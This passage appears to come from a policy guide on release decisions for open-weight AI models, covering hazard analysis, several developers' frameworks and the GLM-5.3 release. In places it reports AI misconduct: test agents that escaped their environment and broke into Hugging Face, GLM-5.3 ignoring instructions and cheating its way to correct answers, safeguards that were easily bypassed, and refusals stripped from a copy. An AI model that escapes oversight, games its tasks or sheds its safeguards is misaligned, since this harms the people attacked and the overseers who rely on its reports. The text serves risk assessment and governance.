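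Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, state which uses they prohibit, and tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities. (They call the framework version 2.0 in one place but cite version 3.0.) Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) describes how the earlier version already reflected growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

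Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under China's internet regulator, told CNR that there is still a lack of regular expert testing to find backdoors in open-source components and to check how well guardrails work. Without this testing, someone adapting a model could break the guidance unnoticed.

The Partnership on AI makes more detailed suggestions, based on a workshop it held with GitHub in 2024. It asks adapters to test their versions, add safeguards suited to the intended use, and try to preserve or strengthen the original safeguards. An adapter that turns the example model into a school tutor would have to anticipate what pupils might ask, which the original developer can't do for every product.

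It asks platforms to set clear rules for the models they host, provide structured forms for complaints, and act when somebody breaks those rules. They can warn uploaders, close accounts, remove models from search results or report serious cases to the authorities. They could also publish a list of licences whose terms are clear enough for them to act on, which would give developers a reason to avoid vague phrases like "appropriate safeguards".

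Platforms have more power over people who upload models than over those who download them, because enforcement relies on accounts. A platform that also runs models for its users can watch for misuse directly. The Partnership considers having platforms review a model's documentation before publication, but warns that this could slow down developers who release frequent small changes. Such reviews might also turn a platform from a neutral host into a publisher, with more responsibility for what it hosts.

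### Whether such terms bind only the law-abiding

A common objection to licence terms is that they will not deter a criminal who plans to attack a hospital. The terms would then burden honest users without stopping the people the board worries about most.

This is true of deliberate attacks, but many harms are accidents. The Partnership on AI distinguishes misuse from reckless use, in which people act on poor information or judgement. The records firm would probably have kept backups if the guide had included that instruction, or if its contract with the clinics had required them.

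Clear terms also give platforms grounds to act. Suppose somebody uploads a copy of the example model and advertises it as having no refusals. If the platform's rules forbid such copies, its staff can remove it without first proving that anybody has used it for a crime. People can still get the copy elsewhere, but a fraudster who depends on a convenient web page has to look harder.

Finally, terms can help assign liability. A firm that ignored a written warning about write access would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms, following the logic of the EU's revised product liability law. The prospect of paying damages should make these distributors more careful, but it will have less effect on an anonymous uploader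 or a start-up with no assets to lose.

These replies are persuasive for H2, H3 and H6, which mostly involve people who would rather avoid harm, but weak for H1. A developer may also write terms mainly to protect itself. A prohibition in the licence may help the developer in court, but it doesn't make the hospital any safer if nobody can enforce it.

The Partnership on AI warns that restrictive licences may push people towards models with fewer conditions, which could reduce use of and investment in the safest models. A small firm might choose a poorly tested model with an Apache licence because its lawyer can approve it quickly. The example developer should therefore use few restrictions and put unenforceable advice in the guide.

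### The enforceability test

Before the board decides on the release, the team lists every constraint that is supposed to hold back each hazard. It then asks:

1. Has a particular person or organisation agreed to enforce the constraint, or does the law require them to?
2. Would they learn of a breach in time?
3. Could they then prevent the harm, or reverse it?

If the answer to any of these is no, the team crosses out the constraint. If no other control limits the hazard, the board should treat it as uncontrolled. The team can still publish the constraint as advice, because some people will follow it.

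The board may approve a release despite an uncontrolled hazard if the possible harm is small, or if people can already cause the same harm with existing models. But it can't record the harm as unlikely merely because the licence forbids it.

In the example, the licence's ban on hacking fails the second question, since nobody would see a private user break it. The agreement with the hosting platform covers only public copies on that platform. H1 is therefore uncontrolled unless something other than these terms controls it, such as the hospitals' repairs. For H6, the clinics' contract passes if they actually test the backups each month. The contract doesn't cover a second records firm that downloads the model without contacting the developer, so the team has to assess that case separately.

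For the chemical plant, a sentence in the release notes also fails all three questions. A safety inspector with the power to shut the plant down might pass, and so might an operator who has agreed to keep a shutdown system that the model cannot override. The team would have to check that such people exist wherever it expects people to use the model. If it can't confirm this, the board should decide as though someone will connect the model to a plant that has no such inspector or operator to stop it.

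## Setting the conditions for release

The fictional developer's board now has a table of unsafe release actions, test results for altered copies, and a short list of enforceable constraints. It must use these to choose one of four options: publish the weights, publish them in stages, offer the model only as a hosted service, or hold it back. The choice depends on what would keep each hazard under control after the release.

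| What the team has found | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every safety constraint would hold even if skilled people altered the model and nobody could reach their copies | Publish |
| The constraints would hold once somebody finishes a particular job, such as repairing hospital networks | Publish in stages |
| The constraints hold only while the developer can filter requests, ban users and switch the model off | Host only |
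| A constraint would fail even on a hosted service, or the team can't tell | Hold |

Holding the model back creates its own hazards (H4 and H5), so the board should choose the highest row that its findings support. If it chooses a lower row, it should also write down what would allow it to move up, because a "staged release" with no stated condition for the next stage provides only a hosted service and a promise of further release.

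Several developers have published their own rules for this choice. The developers differ in what they compare a model with and in who must approve the release of its weights.

### Four dimensions and three zones

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the example release |
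|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anywhere, from a hospital's security office to a rented server |
| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | Criminals, careless firms and the model's own mistakes |
| Enabling capability | The most that a well-resourced person could get from the weights by fine-tuning them | Hacking ability after specialist training |
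| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover from it | Repaired hospital networks and working backups |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk people can absorb. The risk becomes unacceptable when the first three together create more than people can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for judging this. They want one overall judgement rather than a pass mark for each dimension.

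The same weights can therefore be too dangerous to publish in January and acceptable in June. In the example, the hospitals' repairs increase resilience without changing the model. But resilience varies from place to place, while published weights become available in every country on the same day. If the hospitals in the early-access trial have finished their repairs and those in a neighbouring country have never heard of the model, the board has to say whose resilience it is counting.

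Tse and colleagues also argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because no filters or account bans will reduce the open-weight model's risk.

The judgement puts the model in one of three zones. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that the developer needs stronger measures.

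- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for altered copies. The developer can publish in full, with documentation and some monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures. The developer can open access in stages, approve individual users, or host the model while it continues to assess the weights.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

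Open weights differ most from hosted models in the yellow zone. An earlier framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory manages yellow-zone risks through identity checks, filters and oversight of where people use the model. A developer that publishes a yellow-zone model in full can't rely on these measures, because it can't enforce them once others have the weights. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only other organisations can respond.

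Tse and colleagues say a developer should repeat the tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools the model can use or way people get access to it. Moving from a hosted service to public weights is therefore a reason to retest, even if the model itself has not changed.

They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems a little generous, since a developer can switch off a hosted agent that resists correction but not one running on somebody else's computer.

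### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy, which the company summarised in 12 pages on 3 December 2026, covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A model's tendencies matter less when its weights are public. According to Liu, DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. But a criminal who has the weights can train the model to be so inclined, so when a board assesses deliberate misuse, it should assume the model will do anything it can. Tendencies still matter to an honest firm that leaves an agent running overnight.

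DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area, as Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, explains in most detail.

| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without the hosted service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
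| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which the company records internally |

A model's level does not depend on its overall ranking. A model that is mediocre on average but unusually good at biology would be L2 or L3 in biology, though its average score might not show this. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release. This is sensible, but few such safeguards exist.

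Because DeepSeek approves each channel separately, it can withhold an L3 model's weights but still offer the model as a hosted service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can also pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. But removing an ability is difficult. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

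For each risk, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, how much this release adds to the risk, and how much successive releases add in total. It also sensibly separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. These are good rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had given DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades for safety in July 2026, so the policy is a large change, at least in writing.

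Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well DeepSeek keeps to its conditions for release. The company relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, and it hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin for an L3 model. Two honest committees could disagree about whether the same results showed a large enough margin, and the public would see only the conclusion.

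### The example release under DeepSeek's levels

The example developer runs a broader cyber test than the one on hospital networks, with these invented results:

| Model | Score as shipped | Score after adversarial modification |
|---|---|---|
| The example model | 33% | 44% |
| The best existing open-weight model | 35% | 41% |
| The best closed model | 60% | Not applicable |

As shipped, the example model is below the best open-weight model, so it is L1. After modification, it is above the best open-weight model and well below the closed one, so it is L2. An L1 model needs only the standard assessment, while an L2 model needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

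It isn't clear which comparison DeepSeek would use. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026) describes the company's "no-guardrail" test as switching off the protections around the hosted service. The refusals trained into the weights would remain, so this test is closer to the first column. A developer could follow the rule in good faith, call the model L1, and still release a model that gives attackers more than they had before.

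The second column is the better guide because attackers will modify whichever model they use. In that column, the example model is three points ahead of its rival.

Even that three-point lead may be noise. If the test has 400 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the altered model could be from four points worse than the other model to ten points better. Measuring a three-point difference reliably would take roughly 2,100 tasks per model.

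When a result is this close to the boundary, the board should use the higher level. Wrongly treating an L1 model as L2 takes a few weeks and some of the committee's time, but the board can't take the weights back if it wrongly treats an L2 model as L1. The example model is therefore L2 for hacking, and the team would have to repeat the comparison in the other three areas.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

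Thinking Machines Lab is an American company that publishes open-weight models and sells a service for customising them. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reduces the release decision to whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready.

To answer the first, the company asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if somebody removes its guardrails. The second is about defences. Organisations need to be able to repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers need time to build better defensive tools. Both need capable models for this, but wider access also reaches more people who might misuse the model. The company proposes widening access in steps, for example through a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning and vetted defenders, and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

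The company applied this approach to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. It also asked whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, might make a known kind of harm easier to carry out. This second question is useful because a model that scores no higher than its rivals can still be more useful to an unskilled criminal.

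Before release, four outside organisations tested Inkling on general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. The company also fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

The answer to the first question largely settled that case. Thinking Machines hasn't shown how it would answer the second question for a model that did add risk, and it sets no threshold for when an ecosystem is ready. For the example release, the hospitals' reports on their repairs would be part of the answer to the second question.

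### Meta's framework, and what the rules leave out

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to threat scenarios, the ways somebody could cause them. If a model would significantly help with one of these scenarios, Meta would not release it until the risk had been reduced. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. The word "uniquely" makes this a strict test of what the model adds, because a model would not meet it if another model already had the same ability.

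Tse and colleagues cite Meta's current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. If they are, a developer has to settle more of its questions before releasing a model.

None of these developers appears to use STPA. Tse and colleagues refer to IEC/ISO 31010, an international standard describing many risk-assessment techniques, and mention threat modelling and lists of risks as the most established ways to identify AI risks. Meta's 2025 framework used threat modelling, a recognised method in computer security. Reports on DeepSeek's policy describe judgements of likelihood and severity but name no method for finding hazards. Thinking Machines explains its decision mostly through tests.

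A board can use published levels to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, but the levels don't specify the conditions for release. DeepSeek's L2 rule, for example, is to consider a staged release. The example team's table is more specific. It requires early access to last at least eight weeks (U11) and not to end before the hospitals have checked their repairs (U12). A developer could adopt DeepSeek's levels and use STPA to set the conditions at each one.

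### What a release adds, and how small additions accumulate

All of these rules depend to some extent on marginal risk. In the 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify who might cause the harm, and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
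4. Look for evidence that open models would add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that earlier studies of misuse had often skipped some of these steps. A study might show that a model can write convincing phishing emails without examining whether criminals already had enough of them. The approach protects developers from blame for harms that would have happened anyway. It also protects the public, because a developer that takes the fourth step seriously can't rely on the general claim that similar models exist.

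The main objection is that a relative limit drifts. Suppose a harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a developer may publish any model that raises the chance by no more than a tenth. The first release raises it to 1.1%. Six such releases multiply it by 1.1 six times:

1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77

After six releases that each met the 10% limit, the chance has risen from 1% to 1.77%, an increase of 77%. If six companies had published one model each, each company could truthfully say that it had raised the chance by only 10%.

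DeepSeek's levels can drift in the same way. The strongest open-weight model available at the time sets the line between L1 and L2, so each L2 release raises the line for the next model. If DeepSeek published the example model, a later model that scored 43% after modification would be L1, whereas today it would be L2. A careless release by another company would also raise the line, which would relax the standard for everyone.

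One remedy is for the board to fix the starting point by deciding that the yearly chance must never rise more than 50% above its January 2026 level, whoever causes the increase. Four releases that each raise the chance by 10% would take it to 46% above that level, and a fifth would break the limit. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk serves a similar purpose, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review their thresholds periodically as that risk grows.

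The problem with a fixed limit is that once other companies have used up the whole 50%, a careful developer must withhold even a model that adds nothing to the total, which makes nobody safer. It seems best for the board to use the relative limit to judge whether withholding the model would prevent any harm, and the fixed limit to judge whether the total has become too high. If it has, the remedy is better defences or an agreement among developers, since no single company can bring the total down.

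### How large a safety margin to leave

A safety margin is the gap left between the estimated risk and the level the board has judged unacceptable, to allow for error. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a general template for AI developers, bases the size of the margin on how uncertain the estimate is. Open-weight models need a wider margin because the developer can't correct a mistake after release and nobody knows how well the safeguards will withstand attacks that people haven't invented yet.

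In the example, the board decided before testing that it would not publish a model that scored above 55% on the cyber test after modification. The altered model scored 44%, which looks comfortable. The team then makes two allowances:

- **Sampling error:** with 400 tasks, the true score could plausibly be about 4 points higher.
- **Better attacks later:** the team's specialists expect other people to get up to 5 more points out of the weights within a year.

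44 + 4 + 5 = 53

The model passes by two points instead of 11. The first allowance is calculated, but the second is an informed guess, and the model would have failed if the specialists had guessed 8 points. The board should therefore ask them to write down their reasons before they see the score. It can also ask people outside the company for a second guess.

The scores measure the model on one test, so the margin covers only errors in that measurement and not hazards that nobody thought to test for.

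### When waiting is worth the delay

A hosted trial can reveal some of those hidden hazards before the developer gives up control. Whether it justifies the delay depends on four numbers:

net value of waiting = (chance of a hidden hazard × share of such hazards the trial would find × loss if the model is released with it) − cost of delay

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the example model has a serious hazard that the team has missed. Releasing the weights with it would cause a loss of 100 (in millions of dollars, say), and the trial would find 60% of such hazards. Then waiting saves:

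0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3

If the delay causes a loss of 2, because hospitals and small firms go without the model, the trial is worthwhile. If the chance of a hidden hazard is only 2%, waiting avoids an expected loss of 1.2, which is less than the loss from the delay, so the developer should publish without the trial. The two options are equally good when the chance is about 3.3%.

We can use the same arithmetic to help decide when to stop running trials. If the trial finds nothing, the chance of a hidden hazard falls from 5% to about 2.1%, since most hazards would have shown up. A second, similar trial would then save only about 1.2, which is less than it costs. In practice it would probably save even less, because it would tend to miss the same hazards as the first. A different kind of trial, with new users or in another language, might be more valuable.

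It also explains why a developer can launch a hosted service before it publishes the weights. If the developer could switch the hosted model off quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, waiting would save only 0.6.

The weak point is the estimated 5% chance of a hidden hazard. The developer might base it on the 20 hosted models it has released, one of which had a serious hazard that its tests missed. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%, and the break-even point is well inside that range. The board therefore can't decide from the formula alone, but the formula does show that skipping the trial makes sense only if the chance of a hidden hazard is below 3.3%. Board members can ask a director who wants to skip it why they believe the chance is that low.

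The formula also assumes that the developer will act on the trial's results. If the launch will go ahead regardless, waiting for them prevents no losses. And the formula treats all losses as exchangeable, so a board that would not accept deaths in exchange for convenience should use it only for losses other than deaths.

### What companies have to gain

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, and its researchers have warned about the spread of hacking ability through GLM-5.3. Their best argument is that a company has to get everything right before it publishes weights. Anthropic has made some sacrifices out of caution, such as limiting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. But it also sells access to hosted models, so it loses money when customers switch to free ones and would benefit from rules against open weights.

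Nvidia takes the other side, and in July 2026 it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance with other companies. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement to support the claim that defenders who run open-weight models on their own machines can respond faster and depend less on a few providers. In the same month, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face fight off an attack, which also supports this claim. Nvidia makes the chips that run open-weight models, so it gains when thousands of organisations buy chips of their own.

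METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published safety policies, including Nvidia and Meta, so a company can support open weights and also have safety rules. The list includes no Chinese developers, which makes the two Chinese documents of late 2026 more significant.

Chinese developers have mixed motives as well. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes various strategies for making money from the popularity of open-weight models, and finds their long-term prospects uncertain. It also finds that government support has played a substantial role and may not last. A company unsure of its future revenue and government support might publish weights now to attract users, then keep the weights of later models private.

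DeepSeek's L3 rule keeps the strongest models on a hosted service, which may be safer but also means that people have to pay DeepSeek to use them. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the rule was motivated by caution or profit. Z.ai, which co-wrote the zones framework, has the opposite interest, since it benefits from rules that allow publication.

If a company benefits from an argument, that is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument false. The example board should be equally suspicious of its own arguments. It should write down how much money it expects from each of the four options and have someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the decision review the evidence.

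### The release record

The board finishes by writing a release record, which sets out what it decided and why. DeepSeek promises a short public version of this in its model cards: a statement that it has assessed the model, the areas of risk it covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for release, according to Cheng. The full record needs more. For the example release, it might look like this (all details invented):

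| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Publish the safety-trained weights in stages. Offer a hosted service to the public for eight weeks, then publish the weights if every condition holds. Don't publish the base model. |
| Conditions | The hospitals confirm that their repairs work. The hosted trial reveals no serious flaw that remains uncorrected. The download page contains only the approved files. |
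| Evidence | The altered model's score of 44%, with the specialists' skills, budget and time. The repeat test on hospital networks. The four trials of whole systems. |
| Remaining hazards | A private user can remove the refusals (H1). Some reusers will never install fixes (H3). Somebody may connect the model to a chemical plant (H6). |
| Dissent | The head of safety considers the two-point margin too small and would wait for a second team to attack the weights. |
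| Commercial stake | Expected income under each of the four options. |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after 90 days, or sooner if anyone changes the weights, the tools or the release channel. |
| Signatory | The chair of the board, by name. |

If the hospitals report that a tenth of their repairs have failed, the second stage automatically stays closed. Anyone who wants to go ahead then has to justify opening it.

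The evidence should include who paid for each test and whether the funder could change the findings. Concordia AI disclosed both about its assessment for DeepSeek, which is more informative than just calling an assessment "independent". The evidence should also include results that count against the release and tests that the team planned but didn't run.

The board writes down why it is willing to accept each remaining hazard. An unenforceable ban in the licence doesn't count as a reason. For H1, the reason might be that the repaired hospitals can withstand the altered model and that the model can't enter any network that existing open-weight models can't. If the board has no reason it would defend to the people affected, it should return to the table of decisions and choose a lower row.

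People who disagree should write their own entries, since a summary by the majority tends to soften their objections. The head of safety should state what evidence would resolve the objection, which in this case is the result of a second attempt to modify the weights. The board must then either pay for the attempt or explain why it won't.

The public version of the record can leave out the methods that defeated the safeguards and the names of hospitals with weak networks. It should still give the conditions, the main results and the remaining hazards, because anyone reusing the model needs to know what the developer couldn't control. At least one reviewer outside the company should see the full record.

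The chair can rely on specialists, who can each sign for the evidence they produced, but only the chair signs to accept the remaining risk. The chair should sign before the upload starts, on the same page that records the head of safety's objection.

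## Monitoring after release and revising the next decision

Suppose the hospitals confirm that their repairs work, the eight-week hosted trial reveals no serious flaw, and the fictional developer publishes the weights. The developer still has logs from its own service, but for every other copy it depends on what outsiders notice and choose to report.

### What a developer can still learn

| Source | What it can reveal | How it fails |
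|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | Downloads, complaints, uploads that break the rules | It covers one platform, and a download isn't a user |
| Researchers and reusers | Flaws, accidents, new ways past the safeguards | People must know which model was involved and be willing to say so |
| Public derivatives | How quickly refusals disappear, and what people add | It misses private copies and uploads that don't name their parent |
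| Watermarks | Whether a piece of text came from the model | A reuser can leave the watermark out |
| Fingerprints | Whether another model descends from this one | The developer needs the other model's weights, or at least a way to question it |
| Misuse of similar hosted models | What criminals try, and what works | Criminals who fear logs and filters go elsewhere |

Download pages give the quickest information. On 6 September 2026, the page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* listed 410,074 downloads in the past month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Z.ai could tell from these counts that people mainly wanted to run the model on cheaper hardware, but it could not tell who those people were.

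Testing the popular derivatives is more informative. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026), the programmer jyn describes a copy of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed. The copy appeared about a week after Flash came out, and the group that made it says it refused none of 320 harmful requests. jyn estimates that the hardware to run Flash costs between $5,000 and $15,000. A developer that checked new uploads every few days would have known within days that the refusals no longer stopped a determined user.

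Watermarks and fingerprints help trace which models derive from a released one. To watermark text, software secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model more likely to choose from one half. Ordinary text would use the favoured half about 50% of the time, and the chance that it would do so for at least 130 of 200 words is less than one in 50,000. But this software is separate from the model's weights, so anyone reusing the model can replace it. A developer can instead train the weights to produce the watermark, though further training may weaken it.

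A fingerprint identifies the model itself. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a developer who has the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with the original's. If the suspect model is available only through a website, the developer can ask it questions to which the original gives unusual answers, but the site's operator can block those questions or train the model to answer them differently. Even a clear match shows only which model someone used, and a hospital that finds an intruder in its network may have no text or model to compare.

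A lack of misuse reports is hard to interpret because a developer may learn of only a small share of incidents. Suppose it learns of 5% of the serious misuse of its model. If it has received no reports, there could still have been 58 incidents, because the chance of missing all of them is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. If it learns of only 1%, there could have been nearly 300.

Incidents involving hosted models can provide early warning of risks from open-weight ones. AISI's July estimate put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so an attack that first appears on a hosted service in February may be possible with downloaded weights between June and September. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in July OpenAI's test agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Developers of open-weight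 agents should probably plan for similar incidents on machines they can't switch off.

### What a developer can still do

The developer can warn people, publish a corrected version, ask platforms to remove copies, and help the likely targets. A warning works best if it is in the model card from the start, because people who convert a model often copy the card. Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, a page for a converted version, repeats Z.ai's description of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai's card contains no safety-test results for others to copy.

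Corrected versions reach only people who install them. Similarly, removing a model from a platform doesn't remove the copies people already have, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway published in October 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the image collection that supplied the model's training data, contained suspected child sexual abuse material. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing versions without added safety measures. Runway took its copy down from Hugging Face in August 2024, but another account put up a mirror on the same platform, and private copies and adapted versions made over the previous 22 months remained in use.

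The removal also broke programs that fetched the file automatically from Runway's page, so it mostly inconvenienced ordinary users. Withdrawal can still be worthwhile in the first hours. If 1,000 people a day download the example model, withdrawing it after one hour leaves about 40 copies in circulation, provided nobody who downloaded it shares the file.

Developers can help defenders without finding the copies of a released model. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios. These discoveries protect people only after someone writes a fix and users install it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, in which GLM-5.3 built attacks from fixes that hadn't yet reached users, suggests that developers should spend some of their money on getting fixes to users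 faster.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Selected partners got access first. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety to justify such a delay. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai.

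The caution was justified because GLM-5.3 improved substantially through further training alone, on the same base model as GLM-5.2. By Z.ai's own measurements, its score on CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, while its score on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A team that tracked only CyberGym would have missed the larger increase. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but wrote in the model card that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

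Baptista and Chen describe three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Flash, by contrast, was available to the public on hosting services under the name Ox Alpha before its weights were released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published Flash's weights under the permissive MIT licence before the larger model's. The larger model's weights were out by 6 September.

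### The dispute over the release

On 29 September Anthropic published its report on the model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. They judged that the weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but accepted that defenders could also benefit. An article on the French news site Le Fil IA (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. AI agents wrote that article from another outlet's report, and no person checked it before publication, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

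Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Z.ai. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lawfare repeats a claim that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Axios described the source of that claim as close to the Trump administration.

Groups that don't sell a rival model confirmed the capability claim. Fasano and colleagues note that on 17 September CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available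 model. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular also found, in separate tests, that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it broke the rules to get results. A firm that lets such a model work unsupervised could have the kind of accident described in H6 even if no criminal is involved.

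The comparison with Claude is harder to use because much of the difference comes from hosting, which lets Anthropic screen requests. It is still fair evidence of what an attacker can get from each company's product.

Z.ai had argued in August that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model providers shouldn't control them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for openness. More hacking tests won't settle that argument, because it doesn't depend on whether GLM-5.3 is dangerous.

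### Whether misuse followed

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in October that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including flaws in the coding platform GitLab, and became known as "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it.

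No public report appears to trace the October attacks to GLM-5.3. That is weak evidence in its favour, because investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used. More vulnerability disclosures could mean either that attackers are finding more flaws or that defenders are searching harder, possibly with the same model. A better signal would be the number of flaws that criminals exploit before users have installed a fix.

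Lambert points out that causing harm takes several steps. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 built a website that could steal files from a visitor who used Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit it. A model that makes one step easy may therefore do little damage at first, and more as people automate the other steps.

### What a hazard analysis would have examined

An STPA of the GLM-5.3 release would have treated each step in opening access as a separate action and raised questions that outsiders still can't fully answer.

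| Action, constraint or feedback | Question for the analysts | What remains unclear from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Giving partners access for two weeks | Can they repair what they find before the weights come out? | How many of the 2,400 flaws had fixes by then |
| Publishing Flash's weights | What can an altered copy do on cheap hardware? | Whether the security assessment covered Flash |
| Publishing the full weights | What result would cancel the release? | Whether specialists altered the weights first, and who could have stopped the upload |
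| Restricting sensitive functions to verified users | Does the restriction survive a download? | Whether Z.ai removed those abilities from the public weights or only blocked them on its service |
| Feedback from GLM-5.2 | Did known weaknesses lead to changes? | What Z.ai changed after outside tests |

The last row matters because Z.ai had a chance to learn from the earlier model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, rated that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about five weeks later. It did add protections, possibly in response to the report, but those that ran on its own servers couldn't help once the weights were published.

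The two-week delay looks short if its purpose was to give others time to make repairs, but more reasonable if Z.ai wanted only to finish its own tests. The analysts would have needed to know the purpose to decide whether to look for repair reports or test results.

They would also have had to consider the downsides of waiting. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well above the 32.2% of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, so its release probably did add risk. But Moonshot AI published the weights of the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If Moonshot had kept to the same schedule, a longer delay by Z.ai would have given defenders between two and three extra months, during which smaller teams would have had to manage without the model. Whether the delay would have been worthwhile depends largely on how many repairs people would have finished in that time.

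### Assumptions that somebody can check

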